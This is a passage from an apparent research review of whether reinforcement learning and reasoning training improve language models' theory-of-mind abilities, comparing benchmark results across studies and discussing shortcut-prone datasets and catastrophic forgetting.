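| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
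| RL with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| RL, answer only | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All six trained models got worse at Hi-ToM, by 6 to 10 points, regardless of training method. The 3B models did about as well on ExploreToM as the 7B models, which would make sense if both had learned something simple. Sarangi and Salam also found that their model got worse on other benchmarks after training on ExploreToM, falling from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM and from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM.

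The written reasoning also got worse. Language models acting as judges rated its logical consistency on ExploreToM at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards. Its rating for faithfulness to the story rose sharply to 9.8, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a model that writes almost nothing has little opportunity to misreport the story. They used a 7B model by default. If they did so here, reasoning can collapse in larger models too when the data make it unnecessary.

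An earlier result suggests, by contrast, that training can transfer to some other benchmarks. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which introduced ExploreToM, describes supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions from its story generator. Accuracy rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. The F1 score on OpenToM rose only from 0.39 to 0.46, and the strict score on FANToM stayed near zero. The researchers attribute the FANToM result to length, because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training had cut texts off at 300.

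The composition of the training data may explain part of the difference. In another experiment, the same researchers varied the share of stories with at least one question that required theory of mind, and a high share was crucial for good results on ToMi. At least 78% of the stories they generated at random had no such question. In the released ExploreToM sample, a trivial rule about rooms answers more than half of the questions, so training on it does little to make a model learn more than that rule. But Sarangi and Salam selected mostly questions that required theory of mind and still saw a fall. The base model, the number of examples and the inclusion of unembellished stories also differed, and no experiment has separated these factors.

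### Training on OpenToM

Zhong and colleagues expected training to transfer better from datasets that had passed their audit for shortcuts. They tested this mostly with Qwen2.5-7B and OpenToM, averaging each result over three runs. The ToMATO rows show results for models trained on ToMATO, unless otherwise noted in the table. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RL with reasoning |
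|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, all question types | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| OpenToM, second order after first-order training | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, second order after first-order training | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM with a decisive fact changed | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO with a decisive fact changed | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |
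| ToMATO after training on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| ExploreToM after training on OpenToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored highest on every test. On OpenToM, it beat fine-tuning only on second-order questions and questions about a character's attitude, since both methods reached 95% on first-order questions. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning, at 78.7%. Its accuracy on attitude questions was then 36%, the same as before training, compared with 76% with reasoning.

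OpenToM is a more convincing test of higher-order transfer than Hi-ToM, because Zhong and colleagues found no simple rule that solves OpenToM. A model trained only on first-order questions, about what one person believes, improved by 29 points on second-order questions, about what one person believes about another's beliefs. It still scored below a model trained on both orders, which reached 87.7%. The first-order model scored 59% on the hardest location questions, which ask for the exact container.

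For the test with changed facts, GPT-5 made a small edit to each story that reversed the right answer. If Matthew loves bananas and somebody moves them out of his reach, he will be unhappy about it; if the story says he dislikes them, he won't be. A model that relies on how such stories usually go will repeat its old answer. Accuracy after the edits does not show directly how many answers changed as they should, but it does set a minimum:

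(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

On OpenToM, the reinforcement-learning model answered about 89 of every 100 original stories correctly and 81 of the edited ones. Since it got only 11 of the originals wrong, it must have answered at least 70 stories correctly in both versions, which is 79% of the 89 it first got right. The same minimum for the fine-tuned model is 59%. Zhong and colleagues inspected the reinforcement-learning model's remaining errors and found that most came from edits that left the right answer unclear.

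The written reasoning was also useful to the untrained model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when it was given the reasoning without the final answer. About half of the genuine mistakes came from confusing people or objects, for example by answering a question about what A thinks B thinks as if it were only about A. An extra reward for correctly naming who was thinking about whom added 1 to 2 points.

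All but the last two of these tests stay within a single dataset. There is much less evidence on transfer between datasets. Training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO's role-played dialogues by 2.9 points, about an eighth of the 22.5-point gain from training on ToMATO itself. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 10.7 points.

The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger but is weaker evidence, because ExploreToM failed Zhong and colleagues' own audit. The trained model scores 71%, far below the 87% that two simple rules achieve. OpenToM's training questions include many about rooms and containers, so a model could gain 9 points just by getting better at finding those in a story. It is inconsistent to consider a dataset too easy to cheat on for training, then count a higher score on it as evidence of theory of mind.

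### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the tests are sorted by similarity to the training data. The table covers only Qwen2.5-7B and shows the percentage-point change from the untrained model after reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Relation between the two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM | Fourth-order Hi-ToM-style | Same generator, deeper questions | +54.0 |
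| Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM | ToMi | Similar templates, objects moved between containers | +19.3 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | Different stories, some similar questions | +9.0 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | Stories against dialogues | +2.9 |
| Hi-ToM | OpenToM | Templates against longer narratives | +0.7 |
| FANToM, two options | FANToM lists | Same conversations, new format | −2.1 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | Different stories, deeper questions | −7.3 and −8.3 |

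Lu and colleagues tested mainly on close relatives of their training data. They trained their models on Hi-ToM-style stories as well as ExploreToM, so their high Hi-ToM scores do not conflict with the drops in performance that the other two studies found after training on ExploreToM alone. Their only wholly unfamiliar dataset was ToMi, which Hi-ToM extends. Had Sarangi and Salam tested on ToMi, they might well have reported transfer too.

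However, similarity has to include the form of the question as well as the subject matter. Training on FANToM produced no gain on FANToM's own questions when the model had to write a list.

Zhong and colleagues put more weight on shortcuts. They argue that Lu and colleagues found fine-tuning as good as reinforcement learning because both methods can learn a shortcut, and that reasoning has an advantage only when the data require it. Zhong and colleagues' results fit this account, as do Sarangi and Salam's, since all three datasets that Sarangi and Salam trained on failed the audit. But Zhong and colleagues' comparison of good and bad training data is not controlled, because they tested the ExploreToM-trained models on Hi-ToM and the OpenToM-trained models on ToMATO and ExploreToM. Hi-ToM has peculiar conventions, so OpenToM training might also have lowered scores on it. Testing both sets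 of models on the same third dataset would resolve this. The closest available result is from Sarangi and Salam's ExploreToM-trained model, which scored 60.0% on OpenToM, against 59.2% before training, so the supposedly harmful training did not lower its score on that dataset.

Fine-tuning on bare answers worked as well as reinforcement learning on ToMi but much worse on ToMATO, where it substantially lowered performance. None of the three studies fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, so it is unclear whether the advantage on ToMATO came from reinforcement learning or from the written reasoning. The choice of algorithm probably matters less, since Zhong and colleagues tried two alternatives to GRPO and found differences of less than 2 points on the datasets they had trained on.

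### Harder data and rewards for reasoning

In the later paper *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions designed to defeat shortcuts, for instance by changing whether a character could see an event. Experts answered nearly 90% of them correctly, compared with 59% for OpenAI's o3. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 of the questions using GRPO.

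One version received a reward only for the answer and its format. The full version also received rewards for following a fixed sequence of stages (noticing social cues, interpreting them, identifying goals, choosing a response) and for getting each stage right. It received further rewards for keeping its reasoning within a set length range and free of repetition. The lower limit on length directly counters reasoning collapse. The table gives accuracy on six benchmarks not used in training. TactfulToM is about white lies, and SocialIQA, EmoBench and MotiveBench cover social common sense, emotions and motives.

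| Test | 4B untrained | 4B, answer reward | 4B, all rewards | 8B untrained | 8B, answer reward | 8B, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 56.2 | 52.8 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| TactfulToM | 45.8 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SimpleToM | 54.1 | 89.6 | 92.9 | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| EmoBench | 53.1 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| MotiveBench | 84.4 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
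| SocialIQA | 74.5 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

This is better evidence of transfer than any of the three Qwen2.5 studies provides. When trained with all the rewards, both models improved on all six tests, though hardly at all on SocialIQA. For the 4B model, the answer reward alone lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM and TactfulToM, but adding the other rewards raised both scores above their starting levels. For the 8B model, the answer reward alone raised every score.

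Some of the largest gains should be interpreted cautiously. On SimpleToM, GPT-5's score rose from 74% to 99% when the prompt reminded it of the character's mental state. The trained models may therefore have picked up the useful habit of considering mental states without getting better at inferring them. The 8B model's 19-point gain on MotiveBench starts from a strangely low score, 10 points below the same model's score with extended reasoning switched off. The extra rewards also depended on stronger models, since GPT-4o judged the stages and o3 produced the reference reasoning for the model that scored their content. Rewarding the process is therefore not the only source of the improvement over the answer reward.

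In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue that training on existing benchmarks leads to narrow overfitting. They generated 27,648 training examples by systematically combining elements of social situations. After reinforcement learning on these examples, models of several families and sizes scored higher on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and more data brought further gains. A smaller experiment in *XToM* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on ToMi-style stories, on negotiations, or on both, in several languages. Training on both gave the most reliable results. This differs from Sarangi and Salam's finding that mixing three datasets did not improve OpenToM scores, but the *XToM* models had seen both kinds of task in training.

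*TimeHC-RL* (2025) trained models on five datasets, tested them on SimpleToM, ToMATO and OpenToM, and reports that reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning memorises. Three of the training sets, ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, failed Zhong and colleagues' audit, so shortcuts in part of the data may not prevent all transfer. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's theory of mind in first-person videos. Its performance rose by 30% on familiar material but by less than 6% on unfamiliar material.

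There is little evidence on whether theory-of-mind training transfers in models much larger than 8 billion parameters. The closest comparison is from another field. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of causes and effects. Reinforcement learning generalised better than fine-tuning only for some combinations of model size and training question, and its advantage depended on how well the model could reason before training. If the same holds for reasoning about beliefs, failures at 7 billion parameters are weak evidence of what the same training would do to a much stronger model.

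## Whether general reasoning training is enough

A developer who wants a model to track beliefs may not need any theory-of-mind data. Companies already train models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and the resulting models write out their reasoning at length before they reply. If working out what a character saw is just another careful deduction, this training should improve it too.

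Some evidence for this comes from the internal workings of language models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, with some analyses of Gemma-2-27B. It found a group of internal components that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for Sally's outdated belief, for an outdated photograph, and in a task with no natural language. The paper leaves open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

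Some studies of reasoning models switch reasoning on and off in one model to measure the effect of writing out the reasoning. Others compare a model before and after reasoning training to see what the training changed, which is harder because companies rarely release both versions.

### Nine models on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones. Each of the two Qwen3 pairs is one model with reasoning switched on or off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

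| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

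The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench, worse in every pair on ToMATO, and worse in three of five pairs on Hi-ToM. On ToMBench's belief questions alone, R1 scored 9 points higher than V3, and reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by almost 18 points.

The largest differences were on Hi-ToM's deeper questions. R1 beat V3 on first-order questions, 76.2% to 65.0%, but lost to it on fourth-order ones, 19.6% to 60.8%. V3's accuracy hardly changed between the first and fourth orders, as one would expect if it used the shortcuts that solve many of Hi-ToM's deep questions. A model working through nested beliefs would probably become less accurate as the order increased.

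More reasoning also seemed to hurt o3 on Hi-ToM, where its accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks.

### Answers that may have been cut off

A simpler explanation for part of this could be that some responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. English text averages roughly four to five characters per token, so a response would reach this limit at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster. Harder questions take longer to reason through, so the limit would cause the most errors at the higher orders, which matches R1's results. If the limit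 also counted o3's hidden reasoning, o3 would reach it more often at higher effort.

Several of their other results fit this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They attribute the gain to avoiding excessive deliberation, but a forced stop also guarantees an answer. Either explanation could also account for the gains from another of their methods, which ends the reasoning once the word "wait" appears too often. It raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 57.1% to 70.1%, but raised Qwen3-32B's by only 0.2 points.

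Removing Hi-ToM's 15 answer options raised R1 from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, so reasoning helped this model only when the options were removed. Gong and colleagues infer that reasoning models try to justify one of the options instead of deducing the answer, and one of their printed examples fits this explanation. The tokens used to check 15 options may also contribute.

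Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models alongside their thought-tracing method, and their results make o3's steep fall look unusual. The table combines their figures for o1 and o3-mini with the o3 result. The FANToM figures use the strict "All" score.

| Model and test | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| o3, Hi-ToM | 83.8 | 69.3 |
| o1, ParaphrasedToMi | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| o1, FANToM | 28.3 | 37.9 |
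| o1, MMToM-QA | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, ParaphrasedToMi | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, FANToM | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, MMToM-QA | 55.0 | 71.5 |

On these three tests, the two models scored higher at the highest effort than at the lowest in four of the six comparisons, and the same in the other two. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that effort does not correlate with performance. In their own figures, low effort was o1's worst setting on FANToM, though they write that it was the best.

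Wrong answers came with longer reasoning on ParaphrasedToMi but not on MMToM-QA. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors on ParaphrasedToMi, since a hard question can lead to both long reasoning and a mistake.

The cut-off explanation does not easily account for ToMATO, where R1's errors were less concentrated at great lengths and reasoning models still lost every comparison, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Rerunning Hi-ToM with a much higher limit would show how much of the reported collapse is real. Some written reasoning clearly helped even in the original experiment. Prompting the models to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%.

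### Altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with reasoning on and off. A model earned full marks for a right answer with a sound explanation, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

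Most of the tests were too easy to show differences between the models. All of the models passed the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the second-order ones. On stories involving lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing, Claude did equally well with and without reasoning. On a test of long stories with nested mental states, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

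The difference was larger on 14 new items modelled on Tomer Ullman's altered tasks. Claude's published scores add up to 10 points out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues argue that models already had the ability and that reasoning helps them reach the right answer more reliably, without giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

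That is a reasonable reading of a very small test, but it concerns whether the model reasons when answering. Claude has still been through reasoning training when its reasoning is switched off, as they acknowledge, so the comparison cannot isolate what that training contributed.

Almost every model failed four of the 14 items. In two of them the container is transparent, and in the other two the object is on top of something instead of inside it, so a person coming back into the room would see where the object is. Only GPT-5 earned any credit, getting half marks on the transparent-container items. Claude, with reasoning on, called one of the other two a "classic false belief task" and predicted that the person would look in the old place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the items require picturing the scene. Claude may instead have recognised a familiar kind of story and assumed that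 the character must be mistaken.

### False beliefs against true ones

Kim and colleagues found the same kind of error on a larger scale. ParaphrasedToMi also has true-belief questions, such as one where Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
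| GPT-4o, step-by-step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 |

As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its false-belief score rose by 37 points and its true-belief score fell by 37, so its average barely changed. A program that assumed nobody had seen any of the moves would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief questions, and o3-mini's scores at high effort approached this pattern. On a test with only false-belief questions, it would have looked nearly perfect.

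Kim and colleagues suggest investigating how reinforcement learning affects this trade-off. But reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o and the three other ordinary models they tested all shifted in the same direction when simply told to think step by step. Extra effort also doesn't always make the trade-off worse, since o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%. QwQ-32B-preview had the opposite bias, even though it is a reasoning model.

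Faulty labels may exaggerate the problem. You and colleagues wrote a program that uses ToMi's event records to work out what each character knows. On second-order questions, the program matched every official answer in the category that requires theory of mind, but only 68% of those in the category that does not. If ParaphrasedToMi kept those labels, some answers marked wrong were right. Even then, a model that made no mistakes should score far above 28.5%.

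De Haan and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' results as evidence that reasoning models do better, which is mostly true if the ordinary models answer directly. On FANToM's strict score, for example, o1-preview got 44.4% and GPT-4o, answering directly, got 11.1%. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o reached 40.7%, so most of o1-preview's advantage came from writing out any reasoning at all.

### Size, tuning and the word "thinks"

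Ordinary training can produce a similar bias before a model writes any reasoning. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models from six families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, or 192 items. In half of the versions, the character sees the object being moved. Each version ends with either "Ed thinks the keys are in the..." or "Ed goes to get the keys from the...", and they checked which of the two locations the model assigned a higher probability as the next word. They also varied the order in which the story mentions the locations, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the first or last one.

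Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The wording had opposite effects on false-belief and true-belief stories, as the results for the base versions of OLMo 2 show. The results are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

| Story and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
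| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores very well in the second row and much worse than chance in the last, though only what Ed saw has changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this is because of how people use the verb "think". A speaker who knows that the keys are in the study would normally say that Ed *knows* they are there, so "Ed thinks" implies that he may be wrong. A model could learn that association from ordinary text. The stories themselves did not appear in OLMo 2's training data, so the model had not memorised the answers.

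To test whether the word "thinks" itself was responsible, researchers measured the difference in OLMo 2 7B Instruct's internal activity between matching "thinks" and "goes to get" sentences. Adding this difference to the model's middle layers while it processed a "goes to get" sentence made it more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting it while the model processed "thinks" sentences improved accuracy on true beliefs.

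People show a milder version of the same tendency. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, also found that larger models do better overall. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the effect of the wording grew with model size in that study's larger sample.

Instruction tuning partly corrected the models' weakness on false-belief stories that don't use the word "thinks". Reasoning training raised estimated overall accuracy, but it made that weakness worse and lowered accuracy on true beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues infer that reasoning training specialises models for explicitly worded false-belief questions "at the cost of broader ToM robustness".

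This is the most direct evidence on what reasoning training does to a model's grasp of beliefs, but only two of the model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, had reasoning versions. The method also compares the probabilities of single words, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason. Reasoning might have let them correct some of these mistakes.

### What newer models change

Recent results contradict the broad claim that long reasoning harms performance on complex belief tasks. On HopToM's fourth-order questions, the four models that You and colleagues tested averaged 20.0% when answering directly, 39.3% with step-by-step prompting and 60.5% with extended reasoning. The direct figure covers dialogues as well as prose stories, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two, but the format is unlikely to explain such a large difference. These models, which include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus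 5.5, are much stronger than o3 or R1.

Extra reasoning made little difference where the task was easier. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found GPT-5 almost perfect on a false-belief task at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which left little room for improvement. *OmniToM* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on labelling beliefs in 21 stories and found it 92.9% accurate with reasoning and 93.0% without. Reasoning did not help the model find the beliefs either.

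Step-by-step prompting alone does not make newer models reliable. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested GPT-5.4 this way on 400 Hi-ToM questions. The model scored 88.8% on first-order questions, 60.0% on second-order and 71.3% on fourth-order. It used about 600 tokens per question, so the test did not cover long reasoning. A method that built each character's perspective inside the previous one's raised the same model to 100%, which suggests that it had lacked a suitable procedure.

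It is less clear whether the bias against true beliefs persists. GPT-5.4 also answered 99% of 400 BigToM questions correctly, and half of them were about true beliefs, so it got at least 98% of those right. But BigToM is a poor test for this bias, because o1-preview scored 98.3% on a corrected version while getting only 36% of ParaphrasedToMi's true-belief questions right. The bias may also be limited to answering questions, since false beliefs were harder to create than true ones in Slater and colleagues' planning tasks.

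Three of the older findings still need a direct retest on current models: the split between true and false beliefs on ParaphrasedToMi, with corrected labels; the effect of reasoning effort on Hi-ToM, without a tight output limit; and the effect of the word "thinks" when a reasoning model can write before it answers.

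## The argument that optimising for theory of mind makes a model less general

Several groups of researchers have published parts of the argument that optimising a model for theory of mind makes it less general, though most of them were making a different point. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument.

Riemer and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They warn that AI tends to "over optimize for its training objectives" in ways that are alien to the human brain. But they offer this as a reason to distrust tests designed for people, and they expect that further training would easily solve the simple games their models failed at. They also worry about models losing abilities, but the ability they see at risk is theory of mind. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played well against some partners whose moves it predicted badly, which led them to ask what capacity for prediction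 a model may lose in reasoning training. They similarly attribute the slightly worse predictions of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 models to instruction tuning, which moves a model away from its original task of predicting what comes next.

Assembled from its parts, the argument about training has four steps.

1. Training rewards right answers on a narrow family of tasks, such as stories about moved objects.
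2. The policy that is easiest to learn works only within that family.
3. Learning this policy displaces abilities the model already had.
4. The gain does not make up for the loss.

| Step | Who argues for it |
|---|---|
| Narrow reward | Lu and colleagues, who suspect that rewarding only right answers encourages shortcuts in small models |
| Narrow policy | Zhong and colleagues and Sarangi and Salam, for particular datasets |
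| Displaced abilities | Zhong and colleagues for other belief tasks; researchers on forgetting for general ability, mostly without testing theory of mind |
| Net loss | Nobody |

None of these researchers concludes that developers should avoid theory-of-mind training, and Zhong and colleagues call theory of mind a "must-acquire skill". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions the view that theory of mind emerged as a by-product of large-scale language learning and of fine-tuning for other tasks. If the ability came from broad training, that is some reason to be wary of narrow training, but it doesn't show that narrow training does harm.

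### From a narrow reward to a narrow skill

Most of the training studies use a narrow reward that depends almost entirely on the final answer. A shortcut can then earn more reward than real reasoning, especially in a small model. For example, if a model reasons through nested beliefs, gets each level right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, it will answer a four-level question correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A rule about who left the room first would earn more reward if it were right 90% of the time, so training would favour the rule.

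However, training with a narrow reward can teach a model broader skills. Lu and colleagues cite Logic-RL, a project in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on artificial logic puzzles, a subject hardly broader than stories about moved objects. The skills it learned carried over to competition mathematics.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop in Hi-ToM scores to the ExploreToM training data rather than the training method, because scores fell with all three methods they tested. They also point out that the three methods ranked in the opposite order on ExploreToM and OpenToM. But the best and worst methods were less than two points apart on ExploreToM, so the reversal may be noise.

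Lu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning activates reasoning skills the model already had from its original training. This would explain why 800 examples were nearly enough for their 7-billion-parameter model.

Sahin and colleagues may have found a general skill of this sort in Qwen2.5-14B. The model detects outdated beliefs with certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, and much the same heads respond when a variable in Python code is out of date. For example, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps the old values when `a` changes. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

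They then measured how the activity of these heads differs between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 units on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 for a difference taken from belief stories and 15.6 for one taken from code. The signal is therefore at least partly interchangeable between the three subjects, though the effect was weaker in some directions. On code questions, the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the one from code.

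A model with such a mechanism could get better at answering belief questions by relying on it more, without learning a rule that works only for belief stories. But Sahin and colleagues did not train their model on belief questions, so they can't tell which would happen if they had, and much smaller models may not have the mechanism.

### Why learning one thing can erase another

A neural network stores all its abilities in the same parameters. Fine-tuning changes those parameters to reduce the error on the new examples, without accounting for older abilities unless the training data also cover them. Researchers call a drastic loss of older abilities catastrophic forgetting.

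For one small training step, the effect on an older task is approximately

change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradients g_old and g_new list how the error on each task would change if each parameter increased slightly. Their product is positive when the same adjustments help both tasks, so practising the new task improves performance on the old one. If the product is negative, performance on the old task gets worse. If the tasks depend on different parameters, the product is close to zero and performance on the old task changes little.

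Further training can cause forgetting or transfer, and both are more likely when tasks share components. Sahin and colleagues found that models use some of the same attention heads for beliefs and code, so training on belief stories could plausibly affect programming, but their result does not show whether it would help or hurt.

A model can also seem to have lost an ability that it still has. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt belongs to, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model solves 90% of arithmetic problems when it treats them as arithmetic, and none when it treats them as belief questions that need a one-word answer. If training on belief stories makes it treat 80% of arithmetic problems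 as belief questions, its score falls to 18%, even though it still solves 90% of the problems it treats as arithmetic.

The researchers tested this idea by translating prompts into other languages, which made them look less like the mostly English fine-tuning data. Translation recovered some of the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which instruction tuning had suppressed. The result supports the account for some abilities lost in models from 2023, but it does not mean that every lost ability is recoverable.

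### The check on arithmetic

Lu and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning on belief questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 48.0 | 45.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.5B | 70.3 | 67.5 | −2.8 |
| 3B | 86.7 | 86.2 | −0.5 |
| 7B | 92.0 | 91.6 | −0.5 |
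| 7B-1M | 91.1 | 90.8 | −0.3 |

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that mathematics performance did not change is fair for the three larger models. The two smallest lost more, but chance alone could produce a difference of three or four points if the scores before and after training were independent samples. The real margin is probably smaller, because the problems were the same both times. All five scores fell, and if training had no effect, all five would move in the same direction about one time in 16. Lu and colleagues also chose the prompt that gave the untrained models their best results, which could by itself make the trained models look slightly worse. Training may therefore have caused a small loss in mathematics performance, but not a large one.

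Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions was another matter. It brought the GSM8K scores close to zero.

After practising bare answers such as "red envelope", a model might answer a mathematics problem immediately instead of working it out, as the workshop paper's account would predict. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would bring the ability back. Even if it did, the model would still do worse when a user typed in an ordinary mathematics problem.

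One mathematics test is also weak evidence about other abilities, because fine-tuning can damage some abilities and spare others. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning unrelated to theory of mind, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 33.5% to 3.7% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, but stayed level on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (45.2% before, 45.6% after). On computer science questions it fell from 47% to 34%, with a margin of error of about five points on each score. HellaSwag alone would not have revealed these losses. Similarly, a model that can still do arithmetic after training on belief stories may have become worse at writing code, following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

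### Learning rates and other remedies

The difference between Lu and colleagues' two methods fits a popular explanation of forgetting. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly adjusts what it already tends to do. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate answers somebody else wrote, and several researchers have argued that this is why it forgets more.

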